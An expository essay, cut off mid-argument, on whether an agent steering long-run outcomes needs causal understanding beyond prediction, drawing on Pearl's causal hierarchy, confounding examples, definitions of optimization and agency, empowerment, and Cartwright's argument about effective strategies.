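# Whether steering long-run outcomes requires causal understanding, beyond prediction

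## Prediction, intervention and what the question asks

Predicting an outcome and bringing one about are different abilities, and either can exist with little of the other. Astronomers can predict the times and paths of solar eclipses decades ahead but can't change them. A sailor crossing a bay in gusty weather can't predict when the next gust will come or how hard it will blow, but she can still reach the harbour by using the tiller to correct her course each time the bow swings away.

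She does know something about causes. She knows that pushing the tiller to the left turns the bow to the right, and without knowing that she could not hold a course. But she may not know how a rudder works, or why the wind gusts where it does. The question is whether an agent that wants a particular outcome, possibly years away, can achieve it with this little causal knowledge, or with forecasts alone, or whether it has to understand the causal structure of the world it acts on. Statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on versions of this question, and they disagree partly because they use "causal", "model" and "required" in different senses.

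### Observing a variable and setting it

Predicting means assigning probabilities to future states, given what one has observed. The basic tool is *conditional probability*, written P(y | x), which is the probability of y among the cases where x holds. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses an espresso machine as an example. The reading on the machine's pressure gauge is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, so P(pressure | reading) clusters tightly around the reading. But if someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure in the boiler does not change.

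Forcing the needle is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The notation is do(X = x). For the broken gauge, P(pressure | do(reading = 0)) equals P(pressure), the probability one would assign without looking at the needle.

A *causal graph* is a drawing with one dot for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The graph for the espresso machine has two dots and one arrow, from pressure to reading. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose graph has three dots, for age, treatment and recovery. Physicians choose the treatment based on the patient's age, so an arrow runs from age to treatment. Age and treatment both affect recovery, so an arrow runs from each of them to recovery.

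In this artificial clinic, patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. A patient recovers on A if his age is below 0.4, and on B if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is a positive number. A is the better treatment because everyone who recovers on B would also recover on A, and some patients recover only on A. If Δ is 0.1, those are the patients aged between 0.3 and 0.4.

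Someone who only watches the clinic will conclude the reverse:

- Observing: P(recovery | A) = 0, and P(recovery | B) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%.
- Setting: P(recovery | do(A)) = 40%, and P(recovery | do(B)) = 30%.

Nobody on A recovers, because everybody on A is over 0.8. The observer's figures are correct, and they will go on correctly predicting who recovers for as long as the physicians keep prescribing as they do. They just compare old patients with younger ones. Setting the treatment deletes the arrow from age to treatment and leaves the other two arrows alone. In symbols, with the sums running over ages:

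P(recovery | x) = Σ P(age | x) · P(recovery | x, age)

P(recovery | do(x)) = Σ P(age) · P(recovery | x, age)

The two lines differ only in the weights. The first weights each age by how common it is among people who get treatment x, and the second by how common it is in the whole population. In this clinic, no young patient ever gets A, so the records hold no value for the last factor in those cases. An agent would have to try A on young patients, or know enough biology to infer the missing value.

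Age is a *confounder* here, meaning a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes them correlate whether or not the action affects the outcome. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a player sees only the sum of two dice and their difference. Both depend on the dice, and neither influences the other. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is certainly 0. If somebody announces "2" whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is 0 stays at one in six.

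A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and sometimes its goal, to an action. "A for the oldest fifth, B for the rest" is a policy. A policy's *regret* is how far its expected result falls below the best achievable one. The physicians' policy cures 30% of all patients. Giving everyone A would cure 40%, the most any policy can achieve, so the physicians' policy has a regret of ten percentage points.

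The *horizon* is the number of steps between an action and the outcome that decides whether it was a good one. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe the treatment of alcohol dependence, where a physician picks a first treatment, looks at the patient's drinking over two months, and then either continues or intensifies. Days of abstinence over twelve months are the measure of success. The first choice has the longer horizon, since the patient's response and a second decision lie between it and the result. (Work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, often uses "horizon" for the total number of actions instead. The two meanings come apart when an agent acts once and then waits a long time.)

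### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. These correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three with an invented drug. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Physicians mostly prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure.

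| Level | General form | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X indicate about Y? | How often do patients survive who took it, and who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if I do X? | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | What would Y have been, had I done otherwise? | Of those who died without it, how many would have lived with it? | About 2% |

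The first two rows show the same thing as the clinic example, where a drug looks good in the records but increases deaths on average. The third row contains a new kind of question, about what would have happened to particular patients if they had been treated. No experiment can answer it directly, because nobody can go back and treat them.

A *structural causal model* can answer it. The model has one equation for each variable, which fixes that variable's value from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors, and it assigns probabilities to the background factors. Kaddour and colleagues give the calculation in three steps. The first is to infer the background factors from what actually happened; among patients who died untreated, only about 2% are resistant. The second is to replace the equation for treatment with "takes the drug". The third is to compute the outcome from the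 modified equations. Only resistant patients survive on the drug, so about 2% of this group would have lived if treated.

An agent with the full set of equations can answer questions at every level, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never settle the questions at a higher one. Some people also doubt that all the levels are meaningful. The same chapter cites the philosopher Tim Maudlin as a sceptic about the second level and the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about the third. It argues that anyone who grants that some set of mechanisms generates the data has already granted all three levels, even if nobody knows what the mechanisms are. That seems right if the premise is true, but a sceptic can reject the premise.

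### What counts as causal understanding

The least demanding candidate is *knowledge of effects*, which means knowing how outcomes would be distributed under each available action, without knowing why. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) mentions French canal builders in Central America who discovered that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading and that burying contaminated blankets did not. A builder could act on that without knowing that mosquitoes carry the disease. Much statistical work aims only for this kind of knowledge. *Causal Inference* (2025), for example, compares three formal frameworks but covers only questions about interventions, leaving out a family of models built for questions about mechanism.

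*Knowledge of causal structure* means knowing which variables directly influence which others, including variables the agent does not act on. A builder who learns that mosquitoes breed in the swamps and carry malaria to people can think of using bed nets, even though nobody on the site has tried them. His colleague, who has only the list of what worked, cannot infer from it that bed nets would help.

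An agent can know the causal graph without knowing the effects of its actions, and so be unable to choose between them. Bareinboim and colleagues change one sign in their clinic example so that patients on B recover if their age is below 0.4 + Δ, which makes B the better treatment. The arrows in the graph stay the same, so someone who had only the graph could not tell which of the two clinics they were in. People who say that an agent needs causal understanding presumably mean the arrows plus some idea of whether each influence is positive or negative and how strong it is.

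The third candidate is *counterfactual knowledge*, knowing what would have happened in a particular case had the action been different. It can be missing even when knowledge of effects is complete. If half of the treated patients in a drug trial recover, and so do half of the untreated patients, the drug may have no effect on anyone. Or half of the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. Both explanations fit the trial, and any repetition of it, perfectly. Which one is true doesn't matter for choosing between treating everyone and treating nobody. But it could matter a great deal to a doctor whose patient has just failed to improve on the drug, because if the second explanation is true and patients don't switch groups, stopping the drug is certain to cure that patient.

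### Where the model is, and what "required" means

Suppose a hospital employs two doctors. One knows the equations for recovery and uses them to work out the best treatment for each patient. The other follows a printed table that somebody else computed from the same equations, so the two prescribe identically. An observer who watched either doctor treat enough varied cases could infer much of the equations, because only certain recovery rates would make those prescriptions the right ones. In that sense both doctors have a causal model, but only the first stores one and uses it. This matters if the hospital changes its aim, say to the cheapest treatment that still cures a fifth of patients. The first doctor can work out the new prescriptions herself, but the second needs a new table.

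Much writing about agents leaves open whether they consult a causal model or only behave as if they do. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, introducing a series of posts on causality and AI safety, define an agent as a goal-directed system that acts "as if" it is trying to steer the world in some direction, which describes its behaviour but not its inner workings. *Causality*, a companion post by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses causal models mostly as a language for describing AI systems from outside. This is reasonable, but it means that proving one can extract a causal model from an agent's choices does not yet prove that the agent consults one.

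"Required" is just as ambiguous. If it means logically necessary, a single lucky success refutes the claim. In the original clinic, a doctor who picks A by a single coin toss and gives it to every patient has zero regret and no causal knowledge. If it means necessary for reliable success across many situations, he is no longer a counterexample. If he worked in a hundred clinics and B were the better treatment in half of them, he would do badly in that half. To keep regret low in all of them, a doctor has to make choices that depend on whatever distinguishes one clinic from another.

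Or "required" may mean only that the knowledge makes success cheaper. In every new clinic a doctor could try both treatments on enough patients and keep the winner. He needs no graph for this, though some patients pay for the experiment and prior understanding would have spared them. (By the end he does know the effects of both treatments, so on the loosest definition he has acquired causal knowledge along the way.)

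Published claims differ in strength accordingly. Bareinboim and colleagues call causal knowledge "indispensable" for the learning tasks they define. Everitt and colleagues make a considerably weaker claim, that generalising robustly to a changed environment is "much easier" for an agent with a causal model. Cartwright argues that the difference between an effective strategy and an ineffective one depends on causal laws, and on nothing weaker. Her insurer, for example, wrote to her that its policyholders live longer than other people, but admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Her claim is of a different kind from the other two, because it is about the world and can be true even if the agent knows none of those laws. The coin-tossing doctor's cures depend on the biology of treatment A, whether or not he has heard of it.

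Whether steering requires causal understanding therefore depends on which kind of knowledge is meant, whether the agent must store it, and how strong the requirement is. An argument that works on one reading may fail on another. The sailor in the gusts could not manage without knowing what the tiller does, but she reaches the harbour with very little of a causal graph of wind, water and hull. She therefore needs causal understanding only if knowing what the tiller does is enough to count.

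## What it means to steer an outcome

Steering means acting so that the world ends in a chosen set of outcomes, across a range of starting conditions and disturbances. A sailor steers to a harbour if she would reach it from many points in the bay and in many winds, unlike driftwood that happens to wash up there. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to define this difference precisely, but their definitions disagree even about simple cases, such as a ball rolling in a bowl, a thermostat, a tree growing towards the light, a gambler who puts a chip on 17 at roulette and wins, and a strong chess player facing a beginner.

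### Success that repeats

Engineers and biologists speak of "control" even in systems that may not be agents. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd spells out this usage in *The Shape of Agency* (2021), citing Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984). A system has control if one can model its behaviour in terms of goal states and processes that drive it into those states. The tree fits this definition, and so does a thermostat, with 20°C as the goal state and the heater circuit as the process. The ball fits too if someone decides to call the bottom of the bowl its goal. The gambler doesn't, since no process drives the roulette ball towards 17.

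In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd gives a narrower account for agents, in which an agent has control over an intended result to the degree that it would succeed across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances where it has that intention and tries to carry it out. He describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie's control depends on how often he would hit a home run if the pitch were a little faster or an inch higher, or his muscles were slightly more tired. Bill, who plays darts, hits the bullseye in 11 of 100 circumstances and lands within an inch of it in 46, so his control is 0.11 for the bullseye and 0.46 for the larger target.

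On this account the ball, the thermostat and the tree have no control, because they have no intentions. The gambler is harder to classify, because if he bets on red he wins 18 spins out of 37, or 49%, more than four times Bill's rate for bullseyes. Shepherd counts a success only if it is an exercise of the agent's own causal powers, which presumably rules out the wheel's contribution. But to identify that contribution, we need to know how often the result would have happened anyway, as well as the success rate.

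In Shepherd's account, an intention contains a plan, and the plan has to move the agent towards the goal partly because it sets out a way to get there. He argues that skill often depends on knowledge but doesn't require it, so the agent may need only a plan that works.

### How small a target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, builds the missing comparison into the measure. The recipe is to rank all possible outcomes by what the system prefers, count those at least as good as the one that happened, and work out what fraction of all the possibilities they make up. Then:

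optimization power = log₂(1 / fraction), in bits

An outcome in the best 1/1024 of possibilities scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1024, and each further bit halves that fraction. The fraction is also the chance that a random draw from those possibilities would do at least as well.

A single lucky outcome can still get a high score. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so the gambler's win on 17 is worth log₂ 37, about 5.2 bits, and two such wins in a row are worth more than 10. A ball at rest in the lowest 1/1024 of a bowl's surface also scores 10 bits, if lower counts as better. Yudkowsky's answer to both cases is that calling something an optimizer is worthwhile only if it helps an observer predict what will happen and no simpler description does the job. The gambler's wins don't help predict the next spin, and the shape of the bowl is enough to predict the ball's path without saying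 that the ball prefers the bottom. The description does help with the chess player, because an observer can be confident that she will win without knowing her next move. Similarly, an observer can predict the temperature of a draughty room with a thermostat more easily than when the heater will switch on or off.

One commenter on the essay objected to treating a high score as evidence that an optimizer is at work. Suppose any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none is present, even though chance would do as well only once in 1024 tries. Similarly, a clumsy draw against the beginner is far better than random moves would usually achieve, but it would suggest that the strong player was no longer playing.

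Yudkowsky also suggests scoring the plan instead of the outcome, by measuring what fraction of all possible plans have an expected result at least as good. The smaller the fraction, the higher the score. This keeps luck from affecting the score. At standard payouts, every one-chip bet at roulette loses 1/37 of a chip on average, so all bets are equally good, the fraction is 1, and the gambler scores zero even after a win. However, only the person measuring has to know what each plan would lead to. A player who recited excellent moves from a memorised list would score as well as one who understood them.

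The scores also depend on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, assumes a default distribution, meaning the outcomes one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. On a mild day when the room would have stayed at 20°C anyway, a thermostat scores almost nothing against that default, but it scores high if the baseline includes every temperature the room could conceivably have had.

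### Arriving without a steersman

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system without referring to preferences. It is a physical process in which some part of the universe moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from anywhere in a broad basin of starting points and despite disturbances on the way. He doesn't separate the optimizer from what it optimizes. For example, a room, its heater and its thermostat together count as an optimizing system because the room returns to 20°C after someone opens a window.

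The gambler fails, since the roulette ball has no tendency to end up on 17 and a slight nudge sends it elsewhere. The chessboard passes because it ends in a win for the stronger player from many positions, whatever the beginner tries. The tree passes if it reaches the light from many starting positions and after losing branches. The ball in the bowl also passes, and it doesn't need a sensor, a plan or any parts. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions include such cases and calls them "boring" optimization, because people usually care about optimization where it is surprising.

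A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl reliably reaches a small target from many starting points, despite disturbance, without any knowledge. I wouldn't call this steering, because the shape of the bowl determines where the ball ends up, and the ball can't choose another target.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

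Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%
- Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%

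If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap. They also swap if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so slick that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that finds out about either change and starts going left has adapted its policy.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. The experimenter changes how one variable responds to the others, lets the system learn about the change, and records whether its behaviour shifts. The experimenter then identifies the system's goals by cutting links between variables. The mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which shows that position was only a means. They prove that the procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions, including that agents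 choose optimally after every change. Real mice presumably don't, so the procedure could miss an agent that adapts badly.

An existing thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning on the heater when the room got cold, even if the heater had started to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The tree also seems to fail. If growing towards the light put its leaves in the shade, the tree would probably keep growing that way, although natural selection might change the species over many generations. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues similarly compare a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur.

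Kenton and colleagues say much the same about AI systems that learn from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. This fits language models less well. Their internal settings are usually fixed after training too, but MacDermott and colleagues note that they can still learn some things from the prompt. If told in the prompt that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, a model may well stop using it.

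The gambler is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even though he had no control over where the ball landed. He chooses his bets for their consequences, and would bet on 23 if he learned that the wheel favoured it. Their definition describes a kind of system, whereas Yudkowsky's bits can measure a single result.

### Influence in bits

*Empowerment* measures influence without asking what an agent wants or how it behaves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information a line can carry. Here the actions are the message and the world is the line. For n actions starting from state s:

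empowerment(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

The mutual information, I, is the number of bits that knowing the actions provides about the later state Sₙ. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N. The ball in the bowl has no actions to choose between, so it has no empowerment. The gambler has none over where the roulette ball stops, although he has some over his pile of chips.

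On the icy floor, the mouse has two actions and two possible destinations, but a quarter of the time it slips to the one it didn't choose. Its empowerment over its position is therefore about 0.19 bits. It would be 1 bit if the mouse never slipped, and 0 if it slipped half the time.

If the mouse slips 75% of the time, its empowerment is 0.19 bits again. An observer who knows its choice can still predict where it will end up just as well as before, but the mouse now usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If it hasn't noticed the change, it will keep choosing right, and its chance of getting the cheese will fall from 70% to 30%, even though its empowerment is the same. To do better than chance, it has to know, or behave as if it knew, which side each choice usually leads to.

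This isn't a defect in the measure, because the maximum describes the best possible use of the actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the policy that achieves this maximum a device for scoring the state, not a model of what anyone will do. Control theory's definition of controllability also leaves out the controller's knowledge. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs could bring it to a given state.

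Causal understanding can also exist without the ability to steer. A retired captain watching from the shore knows exactly what the tiller does but can't move the boat. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) shows that one can consistently interpret a machine with no outputs as modelling an influence on its surroundings, although it can't have any.

The original formula also assumes that the agent fixes all n actions in advance. A sailor who had to decide every movement of the tiller before leaving port would have little control over where she ended up. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces how later work removed this restriction. In 2011 Capdepuy allowed the agent to react to what it observes along the way by replacing mutual information with *directed information*. This measure adds up, over all the steps, the information that the actions so far provide about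 the next observation beyond what earlier observations already provided.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend the measure to any stretch of time and define its reverse, *plasticity*, as how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, since both describe the same flow of information. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't both be at their maximum over the same stretch of time. In one example, a mouse can walk through a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. In the last room, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new by watching it. An agent can still gather information first and use its influence afterwards.

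Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. That seems too weak as a definition of steering. Suppose someone wires a thermostat backwards, so that it heats the room when the room is hot. It responds to temperature as sharply as a normal thermostat does, and the heater it operates is just as powerful, but it drives the room away from 20°C. (The measure also has a quirk here. If one considers only a single thermostat that follows its rule without fail, its empowerment comes out at zero, because anyone who knows the past temperatures already knows what it will do. It has empowerment only if one allows for other things it could have done.)

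### Which definitions ask for knowledge

| Definition | Ball | Thermostat | Tree | Gambler | Chess player | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, as engineers use the word | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Shepherd's control | No | No | No | Little or none | Yes | A plan that works |
| Optimization power, if no simpler description will do | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
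| *The ground of optimization* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Only with its designers | Only with its evolution | Yes, in choosing bets | Yes | Enough to respond when its actions have new effects |
| Empowerment | None | Some | Some | None over the wheel | A lot | Nothing |

The definitions that require knowledge require only knowledge of effects. None requires the agent to know why its actions work, or what would have happened in a past case had it acted otherwise. But a definition can't settle whether the agent will need more than that. Kenton and colleagues require a system to adapt when its actions have new effects, but showing what the system must contain to do this takes a separate argument.

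Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities that a system can have more or less of, including representing its surroundings, having goals and assigning expected values to its possible actions. They count a sponge larva as a modest agent, unlike a grain of sand that the current carries along the same path. The larva has no proper nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. Assigning expected values to actions takes some knowledge of their effects, so on this view such knowledge helps make a system more of an agent.

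### Whether predicting and steering come apart

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting and steering. This works well as a division between two kinds of achievement. An astronomer who forecasts an eclipse, for example, predicts it without steering it. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually regard systems that recognise handwritten digits or work out protein structures as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise.

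Prediction and steering are harder to separate as two kinds of mechanism. The chess player picks a move by predicting how her opponent would reply to each move she could make, so much of her steering is prediction. Acting also improves prediction. Chai and Railton describe every action taken on an expectation as a kind of experiment, because the result may show that the expectation was wrong.

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, goes further and treats perception and action as the same process. The researcher Jan Kulveit explains it in the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and tries to keep the errors small. If I expect to be holding a cup of tea and I'm not, I can reduce the error by changing my expectation or by picking up the cup. Supporters claim that the same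 equations describe both. Kulveit says that many neuroscientists now accept the part about predicting the senses, while the part about action is more controversial.

The host, Daniel Filan, objects that people are supposed to change their beliefs to match the world, but change the world to match their desires. If I predict that I'll see a cup, looking at a picture of one shouldn't count as success. Kulveit agrees that the theory needs something extra to account for preferences, since without it the system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. The usual addition is a *fixed prior*, an expectation set by evolution that experience can't revise, such as a normal body temperature. When the body gets cold, the expectation stays the same, so the person has to warm up, for example by putting on a sweater.

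But an expectation that no evidence can change, and that makes a person act until the world matches it, functions as a goal. Even if the theory is right that the brain uses the same mechanism for expectations and goals, expectations that change with the evidence would still differ from those that don't.

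## Why accurate forecasts can recommend the wrong action

Choosing the action that is most often followed by the outcome someone wants can mean choosing the worse action. This can happen even if the forecast of what usually follows each action is flawless and based on an unlimited number of cases.

Suppose half the patients in a city are robust and half are frail. Robust patients are more likely to take a drug, perhaps because they are well enough to go out and ask for it.

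| Patients | Share who take the drug | Recovery with it | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Frail | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The drug lowers everybody's chance of recovery by ten percentage points. But a forecaster whose records list only who took the drug and who recovered will see something else, because 80% of the people who take it are robust and 80% of those who don't are frail:

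- Recovery among those who take it: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%
- Recovery among those who don't: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%
- Recovery if everybody took it: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 45%
- Recovery if nobody took it: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

The first two figures are accurate forecasts, like the clinic observer's. A health officer who read them as advice and gave the drug to everyone would lower the city's recovery rate from 50% to 45%. The forecast for people on the drug would also become inaccurate, since only 45% of them would then recover.

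### From records to decisions

The argument that forecasts alone can't guide action has three premises:

1. To choose between actions, an agent needs to know how outcomes would be distributed under each of them.
2. Observation fixes only how outcomes are distributed while people keep acting as they did in the past.
3. Many causal models agree about the outcomes of past behaviour and disagree about the outcomes of each action.

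If all three are true, records of past behaviour can't by themselves tell an agent what to do.

The first premise is slightly too strong. An officer who knew only that the drug harms everybody could ban it without knowing any percentages. But she would still need to know which action leads to more recoveries, and she would choose the wrong one if she relied on the records.

The second premise has an exception when people's actions are chosen at random. If every patient had tossed a coin to decide whether to take the drug, the people who took it would have been no more robust than the others, and the records would have shown the true 45% and 55%. Randomised trials work for this reason. However, the officer would have to know that the patients had decided by coin toss. That is a fact about what caused their actions, and a table of drug-taking and recovery doesn't contain it.

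A second city shows why the third premise is true. Its patients are all alike, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to take the drug, which raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 60%. Out of every 100 patients, 30 take the drug and recover, 20 take it and don't recover, 20 recover without it, and 30 go without it and don't recover. The first city's records have the same numbers, but the first city should ban the drug and the second should give it to everybody.

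The records do limit the possible recovery rates. Since 30% of all patients took the drug and recovered, at least 30% would recover if everybody took it. At most 80% would, because 20% took it and didn't recover. By the same reasoning, between 20% and 70% would recover if nobody took it. Because these ranges overlap, the officer still can't tell which policy is better.

Recording more about each patient does not always solve the problem. If the first city's records included robustness, an analyst could compare patients of the same robustness, and would find recovery ten points lower with the drug in both the robust and the frail group. Suppose that in a third city "robust" means a good result on a blood test, and that the drug raises the share of patients with a good result from 20% to 80%. Patients there also toss coins, and the recovery rate for each combination of test result and drug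 is the same as in the table above. This city's records match the first city's in all three columns. Yet here the drug raises recovery from 40% to 60%, because its main benefit comes through whatever the test measures. Comparing only patients with the same test result hides that benefit.

Knowing whether the test came before or after the drug would settle this case, but only if we assume that causes come before their effects. The analyst did not get that causal assumption from the frequencies.

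### How general the problem is

Such examples are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one of Pearl's levels are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level, a result known as the *causal hierarchy theorem*.

"Almost" here means that a causal model drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over the possible models, has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions still exist. For example, if one variable is a fair coin toss and a second copies it, experiments on the two settle every counterfactual about them, because the second would always have matched whatever value the first had taken. "Almost any" may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds, since real systems aren't drawn at random and many useful machines are built to copy exactly.

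That worry doesn't apply to the step from forecasts to actions, because every causal model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but different results under some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states the same result, that the level of intervention never reduces to the level of association without assumptions.

The proof constructs the rival model. If the original model's variables are correlated, a single hidden cause in the rival can produce all the correlations, while none of the recorded variables affects any other. If they aren't correlated, the rival contains an effect that never shows up in the records. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, which makes the treatment look useless. In the rival model, a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated,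 but none of them takes the treatment. Treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

A larger sample can't fix this, because the two models give the same predictions for every sample. Song and Cai (2027) derive a minimum for the resulting error in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. They consider software agents that coordinate services such as payment and shipping, where a hidden factor influences both the recorded agent's actions and what happened next. Even the best possible predictor trained on those records keeps a fixed error once an agent starts choosing its own actions. In the drug example, such a predictor gives 60% when the true figure is 45%, so its average squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225, higher than if it predicted 45%, however many patients it was trained on.

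Song and Cai also prove, for a simple linear model, that this error passes along the causal links to later outcomes. It can grow, shrink or cancel out on the way. If each link doubles the error, one unit becomes 1,024 after ten links, but if each link halves it, the error almost disappears. So a distant outcome isn't always harder to get right than a near one.

We can also measure the problem by how much information is missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about what an observer will see, however many variables the system has. But the number of bits needed to answer every question about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, roughly in line with the number of pairs that could influence each other. This family is a worst case, and the gap is presumably much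 smaller in many real systems.

These results are compatible with learning causes from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a denial of this, and much of their chapter is about what one can infer from observations plus partial knowledge of the causal graph. In the first city, it would be enough to know that robustness affects both drug-taking and recovery, that nothing else affects both, and how robust each patient was. The theorem shows only that one can't get all the effects from the frequencies alone.

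### Cartwright's argument from strategies

Cartwright argued in 1979 that two worlds could share all their statistical laws and still differ in their causal laws. She was replying to Bertrand Russell, who claimed that the only laws are *laws of association*, which describe how often things occur together. Cartwright agreed with Russell that nobody could derive causal principles from such laws, but argued that we can't do without causal laws because they determine which strategies work.

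Her main example is the letter from her insurer, whose policyholders live longer than other people. Standard decision theory at the time treated a strategy S as effective for a goal G if the goal is more probable given the strategy:

P(G | S) > P(G)

By this test, buying a policy is an effective way to live longer, which is absurd. (Evidential decision theory defends a rule of this kind for an agent's own choices.)

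Cartwright's replacement holds the other causes of the goal fixed. Let K stand for one complete combination of those causes, such as "robust" in the drug example. Then S is effective if

Σ P(K) · P(G | S, K) > Σ P(K) · P(G | K)

where both sums run over all the combinations. With robustness as the only other cause of recovery, the left side for the drug is 45%. The right side is 50%, the city's current recovery rate, so the drug isn't an effective strategy.

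Every term in this formula is an ordinary probability that a statistician could estimate. Choosing K requires causal knowledge, because K has to include all the other causes of the goal and nothing else. If K leaves out a cause, a bad strategy can look good. For example, if smokers exercise much more than other people, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it, then smokers will have less heart disease than non-smokers. Smoking will seem to prevent heart disease until someone compares smokers and non-smokers who exercise the same amount.

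Including a factor that isn't a cause can be just as misleading. Cartwright illustrates this with the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a larger share of them than of men. Statisticians looked at its 85 departments separately and found that most admitted women at about the same rate as men, or a higher one. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This is a good defence because applying to an oversubscribed department causes rejection. If the gap had disappeared when applicants were sorted by roller-skating ability, nobody would have accepted that as a defence, even though the arithmetic would have been the same.

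One objection is that roller-skating could produce such a pattern only by accident in a limited sample, and that the true probabilities wouldn't show it. Cartwright replies that misleading correlations often persist over time and across random samples, and pass any statistical test people are willing to require. Calling them false takes a reason other than the data, and the obvious one is that roller-skating doesn't affect admissions.

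I think this reply works. But an officer who had learned by experiment that the drug does harm could act on that without knowing K, like the canal builders who sprayed oil on the swamps.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions seem to need only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and someone who sees clouds must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first person needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, while the second needs to know only how likely rain is.

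They express the difference as a sum. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of changing the decision is then

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X)

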